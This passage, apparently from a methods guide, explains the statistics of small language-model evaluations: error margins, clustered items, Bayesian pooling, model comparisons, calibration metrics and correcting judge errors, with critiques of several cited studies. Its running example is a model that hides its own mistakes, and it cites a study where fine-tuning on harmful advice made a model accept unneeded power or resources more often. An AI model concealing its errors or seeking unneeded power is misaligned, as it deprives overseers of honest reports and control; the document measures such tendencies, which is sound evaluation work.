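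Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. On a test with one-word answers, the model would always give its most probable answer, so it would pass the 90% items every time and never pass the 10% items. The variance within items would disappear, but the variance between them would rise to 0.5² = 0.25, and the standard error for 12 items would still be 0.144. Miller advises researchers not to change the temperature and, where possible, to record the probability of the right answer instead of sampling an answer. Recording the probability has the same effect as repeating each item an unlimited number of times.

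Repeats are more useful to a researcher who cares only about these 12 tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Only prediction noise matters when the questions are fixed, and repeated attempts reduce it. In the example, the standard error for the pass rate on these tasks is √(0.09 / 12) = 0.087 after one attempt at each and 0.009 after 100.

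*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), builds on this distinction. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of items and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all the similar items that a tester might have used. According to the report, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If evaluators don't specify which accuracy they mean, readers can't tell what the interval covers.

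A developer who wants to know whether a model will disclose mistakes in its future work needs generalized accuracy. The formulas for it treat the items as random draws from the wider population, so the interval doesn't include error from an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### When items resemble each other

The formulas also assume that items are independent. If three of the 12 tasks involve the same kind of spreadsheet error, a model that hides one of those errors will probably hide the others, and the test contains less information than the number of tasks suggests. For clusters of m items each, with a correlation of r between scores in the same cluster, the equivalent number of independent items is

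n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) studied how further training changes a model's behaviour, using 30 questions in six wordings each, or 180 prompts, for each of two tendencies. If answers to different wordings of a question correlated at 0.5, the 180 prompts would be equivalent to about 180 / 3.5 = 51 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, they would be equivalent to 30. Kaplan counts the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units.

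Large benchmarks have the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the correlation between questions about the same passage, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. This adjustment, called a clustered standard error, needs many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were still too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters came close to 95% coverage at every test size.

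### Using a statistical model of the items

Instead of averaging the scores, a researcher can model how they arise. Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate both how capable a language model is and how difficult each item is. In a simple version,

log odds of a pass = ability − difficulty

If a language model has an ability of 1 and an item has a difficulty of 0, the odds of passing are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance. On an item of difficulty 2, the chance is 27%. The statistical model treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution, which lets researchers estimate performance on items they haven't used.

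Keller and colleagues tried this on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from averaging, but had narrower intervals. It also revealed differences that don't show up in an average. The models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of reasoning problems about tables of penguins and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy problems, their performance on the penguin problems varied less between attempts at the same problem but more from problem to problem. Repeating problems would therefore be more useful for the fallacies, and adding new ones would be more useful for the penguins.

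The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the distribution of difficulties. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but 12 items provide very little data for this.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a related method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its hierarchical Bayesian models use partial pooling, in which results from one group of items influence the estimates for other groups. Suppose a test covers several topics with four tasks each. On most topics, the language model discloses about 90% of its mistakes, and the statistical model gives that rate as much weight as eight tasks. If the language model discloses its mistakes on three of the four tasks in one topic, the pooled estimate for that topic is (3 + 0.9 × 8) / (4 + 8) = 85%,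 which is probably closer to the truth than the raw 75% if the topics are similar.

But suppose it fails all four tasks that involve a tight deadline. The pooled estimate is then (0 + 7.2) / 12 = 60%, which could hide a serious weakness if deadlines are different. A full hierarchical model estimates from the data how much weight to give the general pattern, and would give it less if the topics varied widely. With only a few topics, though, the prior largely determines that weight. Researchers also have to choose a probability distribution for the scores, specify how the pass rate depends on factors such as topic, and check that the fitting procedure has reached a stable answer. Luettgau and colleagues rate their method as harder to implement than conventional tests. Bayesian methods can make better use of a few items, but some of the information in their estimates comes from the assumptions.

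### Is one model better than another?

Suppose one model discloses 10 of 12 mistakes and another discloses 7 of 12, a difference of 25 percentage points. Chance could easily explain this difference. If the 17 disclosures were assigned at random among the 24 results, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The usual 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to +60 percentage points.

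Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. With a uniform prior for each model, there is a 90% probability that the model with 10 passes has the higher true rate. This measures something different from p = 0.37, which is how often two equally good models would differ by at least this much in either direction. The Bayesian figure is the probability that one model is better, perhaps only slightly, and it treats the chance that they are exactly equal as negligible. It also leaves a 10% chance that the model with fewer passes is better.

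If both models attempted the same 12 tasks, the researcher can compare them task by task. Only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed help show which is better. In the clearest case, the first model passed all seven tasks that the second passed, plus three more. If the models were equally good, all three tasks would favour the same model 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. Getting this below 5% would take at least six such tasks, all favouring the same model. For paired yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends a less cautious version of this test, McNemar's mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here it gives 12.5%, which still isn't convincing. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett and Price's method for calculating an interval around the difference was more reliable than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

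Pairing helps more in larger tests, because models tend to find the same items hard. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If both models' scores have the same variance and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, the same reduction as doubling the number of items.

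Researchers can work out how many items they need before they start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% threshold, they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(A − B) / δ²

In Miller's example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 1/12, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 730 items. Miller gives 969 because the paper uses 1/9 for this variance, although its own formula gives 1/12.

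Smaller tests can be enough when a model's answers hardly vary. Kaplan tested whether models turned down power or resources they didn't need. One model declined about 95% of the time, and 30 questions in six wordings each could detect a change of about 3 points. For a model that declined only 63% of the time, the smallest detectable change was 8 to 11 points. For a separate set of 35 harmful requests, each in a single wording, it was 11 to 23 points.

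#### Many comparisons at once

Eight models make 28 pairs. If a researcher tests every pair at the 5% threshold and all eight models are equally good, 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 pairs will appear to differ on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here from 5% to about 0.18%. This is stricter than necessary when the models have all answered the same items, because the comparisons then overlap. Arawjo recommends Šidák's method for intervals and either Shaffer's or Romano and Wolf's for p-values, but Romano and Wolf's only with at least 30 items. Luettgau and colleagues say that a single hierarchical model needs no such correction, since it estimates all the differences together. That advantage depends on the hierarchical model's assumptions.

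Picking out the largest effect from many also tends to exaggerate it. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, Kaplan found that a model trained on harmful medical advice declined unneeded power or resources about 18 points less often than before. This was one of the clearest changes, so Kaplan wrote new questions about it, and on those the drop was 12 points. A researcher who notices that a model does badly on one topic out of ten should test that topic again with new items before reporting the size of the problem.

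### A narrow interval around the wrong number

All of these intervals measure only the uncertainty from using a limited number of items or attempts, not errors that push every score in the same direction. Suppose a model discloses 70% of its mistakes, but the judge that scores its replies counts vague apologies as disclosures, so the measured rate averages 80%. With 12 tasks, an observed rate of about 80% has a margin of roughly 23 points, so the interval will probably include 70%. With 1,000 tasks, the interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5% and excludes the true rate of 70%.

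Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in real evaluations scored by language models. The usual standard errors ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, and were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. On data from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the amount of data grew.

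Even perfectly scored answers may not measure what we want to know. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the share of replies that declined unneeded power or resources differed by only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from a 3.2-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. Yet the first model's activations had shifted, and when the models answered without reasoning, its share was 30 points lower than the other's. Asking more questions with reasoning on would have narrowed the interval around a difference close to zero, but it wouldn't have revealed this change.

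## Why are calibration and depth scores less certain than the main score?

Calibration and depth scores come from the same items as the main score, but those items usually provide less information about calibration and depth. If a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, all 20 answers count towards its accuracy, but only two show how confident it is when it is wrong. These scores also depend on choices that aren't involved in counting correct answers, such as how to group the confidence ratings or who decides whether an answer is deep.

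### Three ways to measure calibration

Suppose a researcher describes ten tasks to a model and asks how likely it is to disclose its mistake in each. Its answers are 90% for five tasks and 60% for the other five. The researcher then gives it the tasks in new conversations, and it discloses its mistake in four tasks from the first group and two from the second.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

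ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The gaps in the example are |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

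Brier = Σ (p − y)² / n

In the example, this is (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225. Lower scores are better, and a model that always output 50% would score 0.25.

Researchers also use the correlation between confidence and accuracy:

r = Cov(p, y) / (SD(p) × SD(y))

This gives 0.03 / (0.15 × 0.49) = 0.41.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If it always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it reports 90% whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong, the correlation between confidence and correctness is 1, but its ECE is 0.45 if half its answers are wrong. The Brier score combines calibration with how predictable the outcomes are, so a perfectly calibrated model scores 0.24 if it always reports 60% and 0.09 if it always reports 90%.

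ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose the model had disclosed four mistakes in the 60% group instead of two. It would then be overconfident by 0.1 in one group and underconfident by 0.2 in the other, and its ECE would still be 0.15. With a single bin for all ten answers, the errors would partly cancel, leaving an ECE of |0.80 − 0.75| = 0.05. Merging bins never raises ECE, so ECE is always at least as large as the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy.

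### Why small tests exaggerate calibration error

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero. Suppose such a model gives five answers, each with 80% confidence:

| Right answers out of 5 | Probability | Gap from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.8 |

Weighted by these probabilities, the average gap is 0.13. Lucky and unlucky results don't cancel, because ECE counts both as error. With 50 answers in the bin, the average gap would fall to about 0.045.

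Using more bins makes the problem worse, because each bin then has fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 50 answers evenly over ten bins, its expected ECE would be about 0.15. With 500 answers, it would be about 0.045. The Brier score doesn't have this bias, since it is an ordinary average over items, but it can still be very uncertain. The score of 0.225 in the example has a margin of about 0.16 either way.

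Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured the effect of sample size on real data. They gave language models sentences about people in various occupations and recorded the probability of "he" or "she". This is confidence read from the model's output probabilities, not stated in words, and a prediction counted as right if it matched human judgements of which version was more stereotyped. For one model, a small version of DeepSeek, they drew 100 random subsets of each size from 771 sentences:

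| Sentences in each subset | Average ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The upward bias at 50 sentences was only about 0.02 because this model was badly calibrated. When a model is clearly overconfident in a bin, chance makes the measured gap larger or smaller without reversing it, so the errors mostly average out. The bias is largest for well-calibrated models, so a small test can make their calibration look mediocre.

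The spread in scores at 500 sentences is smaller than it would be for new data. Two subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences must share many of them, so their scores can't differ much. A standard correction for this overlap gives a standard deviation of about 0.013 at 500 sentences and 0.039 at 50. With the correction, the larger test is about three times as precise, as expected from ten times the data.

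With 47 questions, chance can dominate the result. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on trick questions under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to reasoning at length. With a medium amount of reasoning, the average expected calibration error was 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.049 across three runs on the same questions. Three runs with that spread give a 95% margin of error of about 0.12 around the average, even ignoring the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

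The reported values also can't all be right. Under the medium condition, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.336. By the paper's formula, ECE can't be smaller than that gap, but the reported ECE is 0.050. The other three conditions have the same problem. This matters for the conclusion because brief reasoning is the worst condition by ECE, while answering directly is the worst by overall gap, at 0.493.

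Missing answers may also have biased the results. Across both models in the study, only 42% of responses contained an answer and a confidence rating that the researchers could score. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that an unsure model may be more likely to hedge in words instead of giving a number. Leaving out those responses would make the model look more confident than it was.

### The Metacognitive Probe

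Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, gave eight models five short tasks meant to reveal different aspects of how they handle confidence. Despite the name, it doesn't read activations. The tasks had between 10 and 24 items, and only two of them scored the confidence that models stated:

- In a 24-item task, models estimated quantities such as the number of subway stations in New York and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The score was 50 × (r + 1), where r is the correlation between confidence and correctness.
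- In a 12-item task, models answered factual questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The score was 100 × (1 − Brier), minus penalties of up to 30 points if the ratings hardly varied.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score of the eight models on the first task (88) and the lowest on the second (41). Oliveira presents this 47-point gap as the main finding but describes the whole test as exploratory.

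The two scores aren't on a common scale. On the first task, 50 means confidence had no relation to correctness. On the second, a model that said 50% every time would get 75 before penalties and 45 after. The 47-point gap between the scores therefore doesn't measure how much worse the model did on the second task. It might still show a difference in behaviour, depending on how certain each score is.

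#### A correlation from 24 items

For the first task, Oliveira also reports a rank correlation for Flash of 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.80. To calculate such an interval, researchers first stretch the correlation scale so that the error is roughly the same size everywhere on it:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

Fisher's transformation converts a correlation of 0.551 to z = 0.620. With 24 items, the standard error is 1/√21 = 0.218, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.19 to 1.05, which corresponds to correlations from 0.19 to 0.78. The paper's slightly wider interval is what the formula gives for 20 items. With either interval, the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Narrowing the interval to 0.44–0.64 would take about 190 items, and the formula would still be approximate because correctness has only two possible values.

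The score of 88 comes from a different correlation. The benchmark uses Pearson's r, which depends on the size of the confidence ratings, while the 0.55 is Spearman's ρ, which uses only their order. With so few items, the choice matters a great deal:

| Model | Score | Pearson's r implied by the score | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 | 78 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
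| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Flash is 12 points ahead of Sonnet on the benchmark, but the two models are nearly tied on rank correlation. GLM-5 scores higher than Sonnet even though its rank correlation is much lower, perhaps because a few extreme ratings had a large effect on Pearson's r. By the same rule for intervals, Flash's score could plausibly lie between 76 and 95 and Sonnet's between 57 and 88. Flash's score is also probably somewhat too high because it was the highest of eight.

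#### Twelve factual questions

On the second task, Flash gave eleven of its twelve answers a confidence of 100% and the other 95%. The automatic scorer marked eight answers right. At 100% confidence, each wrong answer lowers the calibration score by 100/12, or 8.3 points, so any marking error has a large effect.

The scorer rejected at least two of Flash's correct answers. Asked who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, Flash named all three winners, but the scorer rejected the answer because it had "Robert B. Laughlin" where the key had "Robert Laughlin". It also rejected "Lord Ismay" for the first Secretary General of NATO because the key had "Hastings Ismay". Accepting both answers would raise Flash's score from 41 to about 57. We don't know how Flash would compare with other models under correct scoring, since the scorer may have rejected some of their correct answers too.

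The penalties took off about 26 points. Oliveira set their thresholds after seeing the eight models' results and advises against reusing them on other models. When he tried nine pairs of thresholds, the gap between Flash's two scores ranged from 30 to 56 points. He reports that Flash would score 60 without penalties, against 88 for Sonnet, but applying his formula to the listed answers gives Flash about 67, or 83 if the two names are accepted. Most of the difference between Flash and Sonnet therefore comes from the marking errors and the decision to penalise constant confidence.

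The choice of questions and scoring rules also had a large effect on the results for another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier draft reported a 61-point gap between the same two tasks. With revised versions of the tasks, the gap was 23 points, and Oliveira withdrew the earlier claim.

#### Agreement among people

Oliveira also collected responses from 69 people on 30 of the items and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement (unrelated to the alpha used for questionnaires):

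α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Only the 12-item factual task had a substantial alpha, at 0.66. The other four tasks had alphas below 0.15, including 0.02 for the 24-item confidence task.

Alpha can be low even when people usually agree. On one task, pairs of people agreed 79% of the time, but alpha was only 0.04. If 88% of responses are correct, two people who respond independently will match 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time by chance.

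Oliveira attributes the low alpha values to unclear scoring rules. But alpha would also be low if the items in a task were about equally hard, because the underlying table records whether each person's response was correct. The models' scores came from code, so disagreement among people didn't make those scores vary, but it does leave doubt about whether the tasks measure what they are named for.

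#### What remains of the finding

Flash's lack of variation is visible in the raw answers, so it doesn't depend on the scoring. Three other models each gave a single confidence level for the whole set. If a company sent answers to a human reviewer whenever the stated confidence fell below 80, it would have sent none of Flash's twelve answers, including the wrong ones. If the questions were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that Flash would go below 80 on fewer than 22% of similar questions. This claim is narrower than that of a 47-point gap in self-knowledge, but the evidence for it is much better.

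### Calibration compares words with results

Even a precise calibration score doesn't show whether a model accurately reports its own uncertainty. Suppose developers train a model to say "70% sure" after every answer, and it happens to be right 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although the phrase has nothing to do with its state on any question. Another model might have activations that strongly favour one wrong answer and report high confidence in it. That report could accurately describe the model's state, but it would count as badly calibrated.

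Oliveira also makes this distinction and says his test compares stated confidence only with correctness. To test the link with internal confidence, he suggests comparing stated confidence with how often the model repeats its answer when asked again, or with the model's output probabilities where a company makes them available.

#### What a probe can add

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. The researchers gave Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 8B four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten attempts at each question. The models reasoned, answered and then stated their confidence. The researchers also trained a probe to predict correctness from the activations just before the answer. They trained it only on TriviaQA questions, so the other three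 sets tested whether it worked on other kinds of questions.

| Question set (Qwen3 14B) | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NaturalQuestions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For example, the stated confidence on TriviaQA had a margin of only 0.020.

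The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on correct and incorrect answers, while the model stated its number without such training. A fairer comparison first rescales the stated number using the same kind of data, for example by replacing every "90%" with the usual accuracy of answers given that number. On TriviaQA, this reduced Qwen's ECE to 0.013, as good as the probe's. But on the other three sets, the rescaled number had an average ECE of 0.274, while the probe's was about 0.056. The activations therefore contained some information that simple rescaling couldn't recover from the stated number.

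The probe predicts whether an answer is right, so it measures the model's confidence only indirectly, and it may use information that has no effect on the model's output. It mostly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

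In another experiment with multiple-choice questions, Qwen sometimes picked the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average score for these answers was still 0.67. If a misconception is stable, the model's activations may be similar to those for correct answers.

Xi and colleagues then used the probe to improve the stated numbers. For example, Qwen said with 85% confidence that York had been the first British city to be a European City of Culture, but the correct answer was Glasgow. The probe gave York 66%, so the researchers replaced 85 with 66 in the text, both in the reasoning and after the answer. They trained a base version of Qwen on 10,000 examples relabelled this way. Its average ECE on the three other question sets was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model. When they left the original numbers in the training examples, ECE was 0.522, although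 accuracy was almost the same.

Training can therefore make a model's stated confidence much better calibrated while barely changing how often the model is right. Better calibration helps anyone who has to decide which answers to check. But, as with other trained self-reports, good calibration after training is little evidence of what the model could report before it.

#### A behavioural measure of honesty

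Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, combine calibration with a willingness to admit ignorance in an "Epistemic Honesty Quotient". Their 3,000 questions concern invented people and places, events after a model's training, obscure facts, and values deleted from a document. The quotient has three parts:

- restraint, the share of questions on which the model declines or hedges (weight 0.30)
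- avoidance of falsehood, 1 minus the share of wrong answers given without qualification (weight 0.45)
- calibration, 1 minus ECE, for unqualified answers only (weight 0.25)

The 14 models in the main analysis scored from 0.31 to 0.81. Şenol and colleagues say the measure doesn't show what a model knows internally. A model that refused every question would get full marks for restraint and for avoiding falsehood, whatever it knew, although it would have no calibration score.

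Even with 3,000 questions, a model's calibration score can be based on far fewer answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku showed restraint on 86% of the questions, so its score came from about 416 answers, while GPT-4o mini's came from about 2,175. The models also answered different sets of questions. When the researchers gave the four types of question equal weight in the calibration score, Claude 5 Sonnet fell from first to fourth on the overall quotient.

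The confidence ratings don't mean the same thing for every model either. Şenol and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate message and told models to report 0 if they hadn't given an answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of refusals came with a 0. Some models often gave numbers such as 0.95 instead, perhaps to express confidence that refusing was right. The researchers eventually excluded refusals from the calibration score for this reason, but they caution that the remaining ratings may also be on different scales for different models.

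Sorting the answers adds further error. Software classified each response as a refusal, a hedge, or an unqualified answer that was right or wrong. Two people also classified 560 responses independently. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 between the two people but only 0.41 between the software and the final human labels. In this sample, the software underestimated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average. The same four models ranked highest under the human labels, though in a different order, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

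### Who decides whether an answer is deep?

A depth score has no answer key, so researchers use a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. *Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) scores depth of reasoning from 0 to 10. An explanation that only paraphrases the question gets 0 to 3, and one with several steps and self-correction gets 8 to 10. Several language models score every explanation, and the researchers take the median so that one unusual score has little effect.

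Brom and colleagues checked separately whether each answer was correct, and found that 17.8% of correct answers had inadequate explanations. Depth and accuracy therefore don't always go together, and even a confabulation could earn 10 points.

The study has 10,125 observations, from five models answering three sets of multiple-choice questions, with three styles of prompt and five repetitions. Each set therefore has 45 questions, and a claim about depth on other questions depends on this smaller number.

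#### How far do raters agree?

Researchers should first check whether people can apply the rubric consistently. Suppose two people read a model's 20 explanations of why it wouldn't hide a mistake. Each calls 14 of them deep, and they give the same verdict on 14. The 70% agreement sounds reasonable, but two people who each call 70% of answers deep at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa is

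κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.29. With only 20 answers, this has a margin of nearly 0.5 either way, so the raters might agree very well or not at all.

Good agreement between raters doesn't alone make the rubric valid, because the raters may share a bias. If two language models both give higher scores to confident, technical prose, they will agree, but their scores will measure style instead of calibration or depth.

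#### Longer answers look deeper

A long answer has more room for reasons, exceptions and examples, so it has more chances to earn points. Suppose a judge calls 80% of long answers deep and 40% of short ones, whichever of two models wrote them. If the first model writes long answers 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, their depth scores will be

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

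The 20-point difference comes entirely from length. The longer answers might be deeper, so a researcher shouldn't simply subtract the effect of length. One test is to add sentences that repeat an answer's existing points and see whether the score rises. Another is to set the same word limit for every model, though this may hurt a model that needs more space for its explanations.

#### Correcting for a judge's errors

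If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct the overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Let q1 be the chance that the judge recognises a deep answer as deep, and q0 the chance that it recognises a shallow answer as shallow. If θ is the true share of deep answers, the share that the judge calls deep is on average

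p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

The first term counts deep answers that the judge recognised, and the second counts shallow answers that it mistook for deep ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose the judge calls 14 of 20 answers deep, so p = 0.7, and it correctly labels 70% of shallow answers (q0 = 0.7) and 90% of deep ones (q1 = 0.9). The corrected share is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. This is close to the original 70% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With the same judge, a model whose answers were all shallow would score 30% on average, and one whose answers were all deep would score 90%.

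The usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or 20 points. The correction divides this by 0.6, which widens it to about 33 points. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about a third to all of the answers.

This calculation assumes that we know q0 and q1 exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate them by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a separate set of answers. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty:

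SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Here m0 and m1 are the numbers of shallow and deep answers used to check the judge. With 20 of each, the margin grows from 33 to 38 points. The version that Lee and colleagues recommend also adjusts for small samples, and gives an interval from 23% to 100%. Even if the model were tested on an unlimited number of answers, checking the judge on only 40 would leave a margin of about 18 points.

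The formula still works if the share of deep answers differs between the test and the answers used to check the judge, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those rates could differ if the answers differ in length. Suppose the judge recognises 70% of shallow answers in general but only 50% of long shallow ones, and the tested model always writes at length. Then q0 should be 0.5 rather than 0.7, and the corrected score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%, not 67%. Researchers should therefore check the judge on answers like those in the test.

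The correction also assumes the human verdicts are correct. If human raters agree no better than the two in the example, the researchers need a clearer rubric before they can estimate the judge's errors.

### Reporting secondary metrics

Researchers can use a bootstrap when a metric has no simple formula for its margin of error. They draw as many questions as the test has, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the metric, repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They should draw whole questions, each with all its attempts and ratings, as Xi and colleagues did for their margins. If a judge scored the answers, they should also redraw the answers used to check the judge in each round.

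As with pass rates, bootstrap intervals from small tests may be too narrow, and resampling doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE. Researchers can estimate that bias by keeping the model's stated confidences and simulating outcomes as if they were accurate, so that an answer given with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of being right. If the simulated tests have an average ECE of 0.15 and the real test has 0.16, there is little evidence that the model is badly calibrated.

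Reporting the number of answers in each bin shows where an ECE comes from. An error of 0.2 could easily be due to chance in a bin of five answers, but not in a bin of 500. If nearly all of a model's answers are in the top bin, the test reveals little about how often answers given with 60% confidence are correct.

Researchers should also name one primary metric before they see the results, because the ranking of methods can depend on the metric. Xi and colleagues' best method for training Qwen had a lower ECE on new question sets than a rival called ConfTuner, at 0.099 against 0.125. But ConfTuner had a slightly better Brier score and was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so someone who chose the metric afterwards could present either method as the better one.

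The plan should also fix the bins, any penalties, the rubric and the rules for marking answers, including whether a middle initial matters. Researchers can try other metrics but should label those results as exploratory.
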